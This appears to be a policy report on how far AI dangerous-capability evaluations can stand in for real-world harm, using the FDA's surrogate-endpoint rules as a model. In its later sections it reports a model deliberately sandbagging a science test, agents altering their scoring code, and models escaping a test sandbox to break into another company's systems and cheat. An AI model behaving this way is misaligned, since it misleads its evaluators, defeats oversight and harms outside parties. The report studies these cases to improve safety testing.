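# When a dangerous capability evaluation can stand in for the real-world harm it proxies

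## What capability evaluations and surrogate endpoints are

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for handling its riskiest models, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Events on that scale are too rare to provide many past cases to study, and nobody could stage one as an experiment. Developers therefore test something that comes earlier and is safer to measure, and use the result to judge the risk of that harm.

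Medical researchers faced the same difficulty long before. Doctors prescribe drugs for high blood pressure to prevent strokes, but most patients in a trial never have a stroke, and those who do may have it years after the trial starts. Researchers therefore often measure blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint ("surrogate" for short), which is a measure used in place of the final outcome, the one that matters in itself. Here the final outcome is stroke; in AI it is mass harm from misuse. Drug regulators have criteria for trusting a surrogate and a record of surrogates that proved misleading, and both bear on how far to trust an evaluation.

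### The kinds of evaluation

Testers begin with a threat model, a detailed account of how a particular attacker could cause severe harm and what obstacles the attacker would face. They then define a suite of tasks that represent the capabilities the attacker would need, and find the highest score the model can reach on them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy, describes this second step. In practice, the tasks take four forms.

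The cheapest kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model completes alone and testers score. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives two examples from biology. LAB-Bench consists of practical research tasks, and WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of questions about knowledge that might interest an attacker. A developer can run a benchmark quickly on every new version of a model, but it stops distinguishing the best models once they all score near the top.

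In an agent task, the model is given tools and a goal and works through the steps without human help. The usual form in cybersecurity is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these exercises capture only limited aspects of a real attack.

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and can adapt to the model they are testing, which a fixed list of questions cannot do. But the findings depend a good deal on who the specialists are, what instructions they have and how many rounds they get (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026), so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

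Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the other means they already have, usually the internet. An uplift trial measures this by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without the model and comparing their success. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers often set "benign proxy tasks", such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because a study of help with actual weapons might break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum ranks uplift trials above automated tests as evidence of risk, but doubts that developers could run one for every model because the trials cost so much.

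All of these tests depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, but an attacker who can get around the refusals will see quite different answers. Some developers therefore keep versions with fewer refusals for testing only, and give them better prompts and tools.

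Developers also draw different kinds of inferences from the results. The least demanding is that a new model probably adds little risk if it scores consistently below one the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment relies on expert opinion about what stops attackers now. If experts are right that novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, and the model cannot supply that skill, the obstacle remains. In a threat simulation, people or models act out a long stretch of the attack with harmless substitutes, which reduces the need to guess where the obstacle lies.

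### Thresholds and safeguards

Evaluations matter because companies have tied decisions to them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Many of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company commits to adding safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help, such as filters and access limits.

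OpenAI has two thresholds in each area. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as "High" if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. OpenAI then requires safeguards before releasing the model externally. A model counts as "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In April 2026 it added lower levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on Anthropic's framework by the research institute GovAI, such company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

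These thresholds describe real-world help to people, but an evaluation yields a score, so someone has to decide which score corresponds to which threshold. Shah and colleagues treat this as a mapping to draw up in advance, and the Frontier Model Forum counts it among the hardest parts of the work. OpenAI tracks a danger only if evaluations can "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A drug regulator would see this as a claim that a surrogate endpoint is valid and would ask for evidence.

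Anthropic, which published the first of these frameworks in 2023, reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily (Anthropic, 2026). It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from a given model is low, but the results are not strong evidence that the risk is high either.

### What a surrogate stands in for

The FDA, the agency that licenses medicines in the United States, defines clinical outcomes as things that matter directly to patients, such as whether they feel better, function better or live longer. Blood pressure is not a clinical outcome, and most people with high blood pressure feel nothing. It is accepted as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for a clinical outcome, because many trials, using a range of drugs, showed that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) reduced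 the risk of stroke. A trial of a new blood pressure drug can therefore measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes, so it can be smaller and shorter.

Gathering the evidence for using blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke took a great deal of work. In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) brought together 18 randomised trials that recorded both blood pressure and strokes. The trials' average durations ranged from one to eight years, and the largest trial enrolled more than 17,000 people. The paper reports that blood pressure is regarded in the medical literature as the closest thing to a "gold standard" surrogate. Most surrogates have less evidence behind them, and the FDA sorts them by how strong that evidence is.

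AI researchers use the language of proxies. Shah and colleagues look for capabilities that could "serve as a proxy for increased risk of severe harm". They also describe a simple argument for testing safeguards, which holds that if the developer's own staff cannot cause "proxy harm" with a model, an outsider cannot cause actual harm. They call the argument naive because an outsider may try much harder. Bengio and colleagues refer to benign proxy tasks, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that even its most realistic simulations often rely on proxies. None of the three compares evaluations with surrogate endpoints, so the comparison below is this report's own extension of their language.

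| Part of the experiment | Blood pressure drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug | Access to the model |
| Comparison | Placebo or no treatment | The means people already have, such as the internet |
| Surrogate | Change in blood pressure | Test result |
| Final outcome | Stroke | Mass harm from misuse |

The analogy between capability evaluations and surrogate endpoints is imperfect. In a drug trial, the person who takes the drug is the same person who may or may not have a stroke. With a model, one person gets access and other people suffer the attack, which happens only if someone decides to carry it out.

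Drug companies and AI developers also hope for opposite results. A drug company wants its drug to change the surrogate. Developers, as Shah and colleagues explain, typically use evaluations to argue that a model lacks the capability for misuse. They therefore want to find no effect, and a weak test can produce that result as readily as a safe model can. Medicine also has surrogates for harm, which more closely resemble capability evaluations. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), an entry in an official glossary, includes a lengthened QT interval, an electrical change visible on a heart tracing, as a predictor of a dangerous heart rhythm disturbance.

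### From a benchmark score to mass harm

Several things have to happen before a model's ability turns into a catastrophe:

benchmark score → help on screen → hands-on success → attempted attack → mass harm

A benchmark score reflects what a model can answer about making a pathogen. Help on screen means that a novice who wants to make one gets a usable plan from the model, which requires asking for the right things and noticing wrong answers. Hands-on success means carrying out the plan at a bench, with real materials and equipment. An attempted attack requires someone who intends to hurt people, and it causes mass harm only if it works.

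CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, describes the same problem as a ladder. An attacker starts with some rungs (money, training, a laboratory), the model adds others, and the harm becomes feasible only when the ladder is tall enough. A model that helps a trained expert with a laboratory a good deal can therefore help a novice without one very little. The guide also mentions two trials that measured different steps toward harm. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had much better odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than people with the internet alone. The other, run in a real laboratory, found no significant effect on completing multi-stage work.

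To get from uplift to an estimate of risk, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining it with the number of potential attackers, how likely they are to pursue harm and how likely they are to succeed. In its simplest form the sum would be:

extra expected harm ≈ N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here N is the number of people who could try, a is the share who would, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of success without and with the model, and H is the damage from one successful attack. Of the quantities in the formula, an uplift trial measures only p₁ − p₀, and only for a harmless substitute task. A benchmark does not measure that difference. The formula also assumes that the model does not change a or H, which may be wrong, since more people might try if an attack were easier.

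Small differences matter when H is very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people attempt an attack and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. That adds a tenth of a successful attack on average, or hundreds of deaths if an attack kills thousands. A trial would need thousands of volunteers to detect that rise in the success rate.

### Assays and responses

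Long before a drug reaches patients, chemists test it in a dish. For a drug such as perindopril, which two of the trials in Lassere and colleagues used, they measure how strongly the compound blocks an enzyme that helps to raise blood pressure. This test, called an assay, measures a property of the drug, while blood pressure in a trial measures the patient's response to it. Nobody would accept the enzyme result as a surrogate endpoint, because a compound that blocks the enzyme in a dish can still fail in the body, for instance if the gut does not absorb it.

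A benchmark resembles the assay because it measures the model without involving any people. An uplift trial resembles a true surrogate endpoint because it measures how people respond to having the model, compared with people who do not have it. A benchmark is therefore one step further from harm. Inferring danger from a high score means inferring first what people achieve with the model, and then whether that leads to an attack. The comparison with assays is an inference from the medical and AI definitions and does not appear in any of the AI works cited here.

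That extra step can lead to error in either direction. A novice may get less from the model than its score suggests, by asking the wrong question or trusting a wrong answer. A determined user may get more. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker could combine two models with complementary strengths to get past an obstacle that neither could overcome alone.

Red-teaming belongs mostly with the assays because the people involved are probing the model, and there is usually no comparison group to show what they could have done without it. Uplift trials that end with a written plan measure how much the model helps with work on screen, while those that end at the lab bench measure hands-on success. Even bench trials are easier than an attacker's task, because the organisers supply the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal.

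The distinction is less clear in cybersecurity. When a model carries out an attack by itself, no human response comes between its ability and the act, and an agent task can closely resemble the real event. CSIS describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

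## Stating what an evaluation may be used for

An agent task that closely resembles a real cyberattack is good evidence about attacks a model carries out by itself, but weaker evidence about how much the model would help a beginner. A test can therefore be good enough for one decision but not for another. Under the FDA's rule, a measure is valid only for a stated context of use. According to *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), the agency's draft guide to the evidence it expects, a context of use covers the type of measure and its purpose, the stage of drug development, the patients and, where relevant, how the drug works.

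Even blood pressure has limits of this kind. The Institute of Medicine's *Evaluation of Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints in Chronic Disease* (2010) reports that the link between blood pressure and heart disease holds in adults of both sexes and of different ages and ethnic groups, but not in children. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood is a good surrogate only in trials that aim to suppress the virus completely. Drugs that achieve this often keep the virus suppressed, and patients do better. A drug that suppresses it only partly also lowers the reading, but the surviving virus can become resistant to that drug and to similar ones, which leaves the patient with fewer treatments. The blood test does not measure that loss.

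Regulators can also accept the same measure for different uses. The iBox score, taken about a year after a kidney transplant, predicts the risk that the kidney will fail within five years. The European regulator, EMA (2022), encouraged companies to use it as a secondary endpoint, an extra measure that does not decide whether a trial has succeeded. In the United States, a research consortium has asked the FDA to accept the score as one of the main results on which it approves a drug, according to the American Society of Transplant Surgeons' *Transplant Therapeutics Consortium Receives FDA Notice of Reviewability* (2025).

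The FDA's *Common Context of Use Deficiencies to Avoid* (2026) lists ten frequent faults in applicants' statements, including covering several diseases at once, leaving out the patients, and describing an internal company decision instead of a regulatory one. "We tested the model for biological risk" would have several of these faults because it doesn't specify a user, a particular threat or a decision.

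### Three classes of surrogate

The FDA's lowest class is the candidate surrogate, which researchers are still assessing and which cannot support drug approval. A reasonably likely surrogate can support accelerated approval, which is provisional and reserved for drugs that treat serious diseases. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check that patients benefit. A validated surrogate can support traditional approval, which does not depend on a later trial of the final outcome.

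Accelerated approval grew out of the AIDS epidemic. Early trials of HIV drugs counted the patients who developed AIDS or died. The Institute of Medicine explains that such a trial could finish quickly if the drug had a large effect on very ill people, or if the trial was so big that the few patients who declined fast settled the result. The big trials could mislead because AZT, the first HIV drug, might help those few while a larger number gained nothing or were harmed later as the virus became resistant. Many patients could not wait for longer trials, and in October 1988 protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs.

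Doctors had noticed that as HIV infection advanced, patients lost CD4 cells, the white blood cells that the virus attacks. In 1991 the FDA approved the drug didanosine based on CD4 counts, and in 1992 it issued a general rule for drugs treating serious or life-threatening conditions without an available therapy. A company could rely on a surrogate measure that was "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, provided it confirmed the benefit afterwards. In 1993 Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned that once a drug was approved, companies might neglect careful trials and regulators would find it very hard to withdraw the drug.

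Congress tightened the rule in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022. The FDA may now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. It must set the conditions of the trial by the day of approval, and these can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must report progress every 180 days, and they break the law if they do not pursue the trial with due diligence. The act also gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing an approval when the trial fails or never finishes.

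The classes are less distinct in practice than on paper. A study in the medical journal JAMA, summarised in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were regular approvals that relied on surrogates to extend a drug to new uses. Yet the evidence for cancer surrogates is often weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* cites a review of 15 studies in which the FDA tested such surrogates, only one of which found a strong correlation with survival. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* has more than 200 entries and does not show how good the evidence for each one is. It comes with a warning that a surrogate suited to one programme may not suit another, but drug developers still treat it as a list to choose from. An AI developer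 who points to other companies' reliance on a benchmark to justify using it is making a similar mistake.

### How the FDA qualifies a measure

Companies usually argue for a surrogate in a single drug's application, so the next company has to argue for it again. The Biomarker Qualification Program, which the FDA started in 2007 and Congress wrote into law in 2016, offers an alternative. A biomarker is any measurable characteristic of the body that indicates disease or a response to treatment, and surrogates are one kind. Once the FDA has qualified a biomarker, any company can use it within its context of use without having to argue for it again.

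The regulatory news service AgencyIQ describes the three steps of the process in *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. The applicant first submits a letter of intent, which the FDA aims to review within three months. The letter describes the biomarker, the need for it, a single context of use and the scientific reasons for expecting it to work. The FDA (2025) accepted one such letter for liver stiffness as a reasonably likely surrogate in adults with a severe fatty liver disease. Acceptance only allows the applicant to continue and does not endorse the measure.

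The applicant next submits a qualification plan that describes its existing evidence, the gaps and the studies that would fill them. The FDA aims to review the plan within six months. The applicant then carries out the plan and submits a full qualification package with the methods and results. The FDA aims to decide within ten months.

Reviewers ask for analytical validation, which shows that the test accurately and repeatably measures what it is supposed to, and for clinical validation, which shows that the measurement is related to a clinical outcome. For clinical validation, the FDA wants a plausible account of where the biomarker sits in the disease process, along with data from several independent sources. It gives most weight to studies designed in advance to test the relationship and prefers applicants to fix their analysis plan before they see the results, but it sets no numerical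 pass mark.

The strength of evidence the FDA requires for a biomarker depends on what would happen if the biomarker were wrong. Its guide gives the example of a safety biomarker, which warns of a drug's toxic effects. If it misses real toxicity, trial volunteers may be harmed, and if it gives a false alarm, a company may abandon a drug that would have helped many people. An applicant can reduce both risks by using the new biomarker alongside existing safety checks. The FDA can tolerate more uncertainty when the benefits of relying on a measure far outweigh the risks, or when a backup limits the damage, but it expects stronger evidence when the benefits only slightly outweigh the risks.

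### The programme's record

The programme has qualified few biomarkers. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from a patient advocacy group, reports that 61 projects had entered the programme by July 2025. Eight had led to qualification, and about half had not got past the letter of intent. The FDA qualified three more biomarkers in November and December 2025, its first since 2018. One of them, bone mineral density, was the programme's first surrogate, which the FDA (2025) accepted as a predictor of fractures in post-menopausal women with osteoporosis.

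In mid-May 2026, AgencyIQ counted eleven qualified biomarkers and still only one surrogate. The most advanced candidate for a second surrogate was the iBox score, which the FDA had aimed to decide on in April.

Critics blame the process. The median FDA review of a letter or a plan took more than twice the target time, and applicants took a median of more than two and a half years to prepare a plan. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the programme slow and opaque and argues that this discourages anyone from paying for the work. The organisation that gets a surrogate qualified bears the cost, but every competitor may use the result. Friends of Cancer Research wants Congress to create tiers of qualification, so that a measure could gain limited recognition early and wider recognition as evidence builds.

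A mistake in qualifying a surrogate can spread, because every later company can rely on it. If the FDA wrongly accepts a surrogate for one drug, the damage may stop with that drug. The Institute for Progress concedes that this difference justifies extra care in qualification. The weak evidence behind many cancer surrogates also suggests that the FDA, using the quicker route of accepting surrogates one drug at a time, has let through some that a stricter review might have stopped.

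Much of the delay, however, comes more from limited resources and unclear instructions than from high standards. The programme has no dedicated funding, and in AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* the FDA acknowledges that reviews stall when staff shortages leave no suitable expert available. One applicant described long gaps between stages and uncertainty about what evidence the agency would accept. More staff and clearer instructions would shorten the wait without lowering the standard of proof. AI developers have even more reason to want speed, because they release new models every few months and a model may be out of use before a two-year study of it ends.

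*Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a preliminary roadmap published by the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy in July 2026, deals mainly with the route through individual drug applications. It proposes that the evidence required should depend on how much uncertainty a proposed use creates, not only on the type of biomarker. It also recommends that the FDA explain how specific a context of use should be, because a narrow context ties the evidence to a real decision but very narrow ones would fragment the research. Regulators consulted by the institute cautioned that decisions that look inconsistent to companies may reflect real differences in the disease, the drug or the risk of error.

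### A statement for a virology benchmark

Suppose a developer has a benchmark of several hundred questions on practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment failed, and knows how practising virologists score on it. The benchmark's context of use, in the short format the FDA recommends, might be "a benchmark of virology knowledge to support release without added biological safeguards". The table gives the details of this invented example, which adapts the FDA's elements to AI. No developer or regulator has adopted it.

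| Element | What the statement covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose models that the developer runs on its own computers and can withdraw | Models that anyone can download; models built for biology |
| Users | People with a science degree but no virology training, alone or in small groups | Trained virologists; government weapons programmes |
| Threat | Making a known virus that could cause an epidemic | Designing a new virus; toxins; chemical weapons |
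| Safeguards | Testers score a version trained not to refuse; the released version has no filters specific to biology | How well any filter works |
| Decision | Release without added biological safeguards if the model scores below the average practising virologist | Adding safeguards because of a high score; halting development |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools | Any later model |

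A developer could fill in this table even for a worthless benchmark, because the statement only specifies what the evidence would have to show. Here, the evidence would have to show that models scoring below the cutoff do not give people without virology training meaningful help in making such a virus.

Using a high score to justify adding safeguards needs a separate statement, because the consequences of error are different. A misleadingly high score leads the developer to put filters on a harmless model, and some legitimate researchers lose useful answers. If a low score is misleading, the developer releases a dangerous model with no biological filters. By the FDA's reasoning, relying on a low score requires much stronger evidence.

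A simple calculation shows how much stronger. Let q be the chance that a low-scoring model is in fact dangerous, L the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without filters, and C the cost of putting filters on a safe one. Releasing without filters is the better choice only if

q × L < (1 − q) × C, which means q < C / (C + L)

If L is 999 times C, then q must be below one in a thousand. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 models in every 100 are dangerous, and that 9 of those 10 score high on the benchmark while 80 of the 90 safe ones score low. Of the 81 models with low scores, one is dangerous, so a low-scoring model has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is about twelve times the limit, even though the benchmark catches nine dangerous models out of ten. A lower cutoff would miss fewer dangerous models, but the developer would have to put filters on more safe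 ones. The FDA does not use this formula, though its guide recommends weighing the same two kinds of error when choosing a cutoff.

The entry for models can be too narrow or too broad. If it covered only one version of one model, the developer would have to gather new evidence for every release. If it covered all AI models, it would include systems built for biology, which might help an attacker in ways that general questions do not detect. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy suggests that companies plan for "bridging", which means showing that old evidence still applies after a test changes. For instance, a developer that had to replace leaked questions could run the old and new sets on the same models and compare the scores.

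The idea of an expiry date comes from accelerated approval. A provisional decision makes sense only if someone can reverse it. A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the statement excludes downloadable models. A further condition, based on the 2022 law, would be that a study of what people actually achieve with the model is already running on the day of release.

### Assumptions the statement brings into view

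*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a related demand of AI developers without drawing on the medical rules. It argues that developers who rely on evaluations should publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one to independent experts. It names three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe: the developer has thought of all the relevant threats, the test tasks are a good measure of the dangerous task, and the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. Each corresponds to part of the virology statement.

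Comparing the entries for users and decision reveals the assumption about threats. The evidence concerns people without virology training, but a release without filters gives the model to everyone, including trained virologists. The developer has to produce separate evidence about experts, argue that they gain too little from the model to matter, or limit who gets access. Reporting only a low score would hide this gap. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to cover the threats from human attackers, though well-resourced states would be difficult. They are much more doubtful that developers can cover the threats from models acting on their own, which might find routes to harm that no person has considered.

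The decision also depends on how well the test measures the danger. Barnett and Thiergart explain that a low score is reassuring only if success on the test is necessary for success at the dangerous task. In the virology example, every model that could give a beginner meaningful help would have to score above the cutoff. This condition fails if there is an easier way to make the virus that avoids the problems in the questions, or if a beginner can succeed with a model that is often wrong by trying repeatedly or checking its answers elsewhere. A high correlation between scores and real help would not be enough, because a few low-scoring models that do give real help are enough to cause the harm.

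Elicitation matters for the entry on safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers may get more out of a model than ordinary attackers can if the testers have more access, for example to versions without safety training, while the public can use the model only through a service that the developer monitors. Testers have that advantage under the virology statement. They would lose much of it if the developer later let customers retrain the model, which is one reason to end the statement early if that happens.

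The paper has a longer list of assumptions for predictions about future models. One is that the developer tracks everything that makes models more capable, including computing power, better data and new training methods. Most of these assumptions don't apply to the virology statement because it excludes later models. But its six-month term still assumes that users will not discover prompts or tools in that time that raise the released model well above its tested score. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators have no track record of accurate forecasts to support such claims.

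They argue that development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. The FDA is more flexible, since it accepts weaker evidence where the benefits are large or a backup limits the harm. The FDA's approach seems better suited to the virology benchmark, because the developer has an option between unrestricted release and a halt. If it cannot justify one of the assumptions, it can no longer rely on the low score and has to add the biological filters before release. The claim that the filters are good enough is separate and needs its own context of use.

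## Whether the test measures the capability

In the virology example, a developer who releases a model without biological filters is relying on the score being right. Medical researchers check their instruments before they ask whether a measurement predicts illness. This check is called analytical validation, and it is one of the two kinds of validation that the FDA's reviewers ask for. For example, a blood pressure cuff that is too small for the arm gives too high a reading, and evidence linking blood pressure to stroke does not correct the error. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), analytical validation applies to a specified protocol, which may cover details such as how laboratories store samples.

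For an evaluation, analytical validation would mean showing that the score reflects what the model can do, whether or not that ability leads to harm. The protocol would cover the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring. AI researchers usually use a broader term from psychology, construct validity, for whether a test measures what its designers intend. Applying the medical term, analytical validation, to evaluations is an inference from the two definitions.

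The direction of an error matters as much as its size, because a misleadingly low score can do far more damage than a misleadingly high one.

### Errors that make a model look weaker

The most common way to underestimate a model is weak elicitation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10 per cent by installing software packages that the standard setup lacked. It also reports that in other cybersecurity tests, each tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process added roughly the same amount to its score, up to 50 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A test that stops the model early will therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could get from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR,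 an organisation that tests advanced models, found that elicitation made more difference than the model's version on some agent tasks.

The way testers combine repeated attempts can also hide an ability. Suppose a model solves a task in half of its attempts, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts:

chance of solving it every time = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

chance of solving it at least once = 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97 per cent

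An airline that wants a reliable customer service agent cares about the first figure, while an attacker who can recognise a success and retry after a failure cares about the second.

Refusals also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test on which the UK government's AI Security Institute underestimated models because the scoring counted it as a failure when a model refused or stopped engaging with the task. Testing a version trained not to refuse avoids this problem, but the extra training may damage the model's abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), mentions two chemical and biological tests on which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

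A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers to science questions after reasoning that a high score would count against it. These cases show that sandbagging happens, but not how often. A model that can recognise a test could sandbag only when it is being tested, and testers would then see a weaker model than users do.

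Faulty scoring can raise or lower a score, but the best-documented cases lowered it. Kirgis and colleagues studied the benchmark τ-Bench Airline using logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. In this benchmark, a simulated customer contacts an airline, and the agent must look up and change bookings while following the company's written policy. The researchers took results from 13 models on 50 tasks and began with the tasks that almost every agent failed. Two language models judged whether the fault lay with the agent or the task, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

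Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across all 50 tasks, agents succeeded in all five attempts 20.8 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 40.0 per cent on the 25 sound tasks, which implies a rate of under 2 per cent on the flawed ones.

Part of that difference comes from the method, because a search that starts from failures will find tasks that wrongly denied credit but tend to overlook tasks that wrongly gave it. Still, a separate team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the 25. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers who see a score of zero over many attempts to suspect the task before concluding that the model is incapable.

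### Errors that make a model look stronger

Contamination occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Scores dropped significantly on a new set of similar questions, probably because the originals were in the models' training data. The review recommends keeping some questions private so that testers can check for contamination.

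Leaked information can change which ability a test measures. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) describes a task in which a model must find a security flaw in a piece of code and use it to obtain hidden information. If the flaw was in the training data, the model can skip the search, and the task measures only whether it can exploit a known flaw. The same is true if the model can look up the flaw online. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, agents found published solutions containing the exact answers. Cutting off the internet prevents such lookups but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

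Developers may also train models on material that resembles a test. Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that this practice, though not cheating, distorts comparisons because some models get more of this training than others. Developers have little commercial reason to seek a high score on a weapons test, but they have more reason to train for the skills in LAB-Bench, since paying customers want help with biology research.

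Agents can find unintended shortcuts, and some have altered the code that scores them to report success. The score then overstates the ability the test was designed to measure, but the shortcut may be evidence of a different ability. For instance, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the break-in was better evidence of danger than any score they gained from it.

### When the test runs out of room

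A benchmark is saturated once it can no longer separate the best models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found a likely case in OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI had used the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, in a format with one correct choice per question. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59 per cent. The test's designers later ran both models in a harder format that required picking every correct choice, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference between the two sets of results.

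Based on the first set of results, a developer who had judged o1 safe could have argued that o3 added little risk. A score of 59 per cent may be a ceiling even though it doesn't look like one, because errors in an answer key can stop even the best models well short of full marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that this happened on the biology questions in WMDP. According to a 2026 study that Koyejo cites, close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

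### How common the weaknesses are

To measure how well researchers validate their benchmarks, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' own judgements were not clear-cut, since agreement on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

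Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. This matters most for short tests. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model answered half of them correctly, and the questions were a random sample of those the testers could have asked, the 95 per cent margin of error would be

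1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 33) ≈ 0.17

or 17 percentage points either way. With a cutoff of 60 per cent, nobody could tell from that result which side of the line the model was really on.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Of these, 81 per cent covered only known risks defined in advance, 79 per cent relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and 89 per cent used fixed data, which is easier to leak. Only 38 per cent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The team describes its counts as indicative. Many of the benchmarks test behaviour, such as bias or toxic language, rather than capability.

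Neither review set out to assess the private tests that AI companies run before release, so the percentages may not apply to those tests. But publication at a respected conference does not guarantee that a benchmark is valid, so a company that uses a published benchmark still has to check it.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

If a model solves a virology problem without having seen the answer, it is able to solve that problem. If it fails, all the testers know is that it failed with their prompts, tools and budget. Let T be the set of elicitation methods that the testers tried and A the set that attackers could use. If A includes everything in T, then

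best score with methods in T ≤ best score with methods in A

The testers' result is therefore a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. OpenAI accepts this in its report on o3, which Reed and colleagues quote: "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) explains that the result is not an upper bound because someone outside the company may have better software, more computing power or a better idea of what the model is good at.

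Even the lower bound holds only if the score is valid. A model that memorised the answers or altered the scoring code may be less capable than its result suggests, so testers need to rule out such problems before they treat a success as proof. The bound also assumes that attackers can do everything the testers did. When testers have the extra access that Barnett and Thiergart describe, their failure to find a dangerous ability is more reassuring.

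Failing a test is also stronger evidence that a model lacks the capability if the test is much easier than the real task. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. A model that scores below 60 is very unlikely to give expert help at a laboratory bench, because giving that help is much harder than choosing from a list. A score above 60 would be only weak evidence of danger and a reason to test further. A low score is informative only if the model performed as well as it could, so refusals and sandbagging would undermine the inference.

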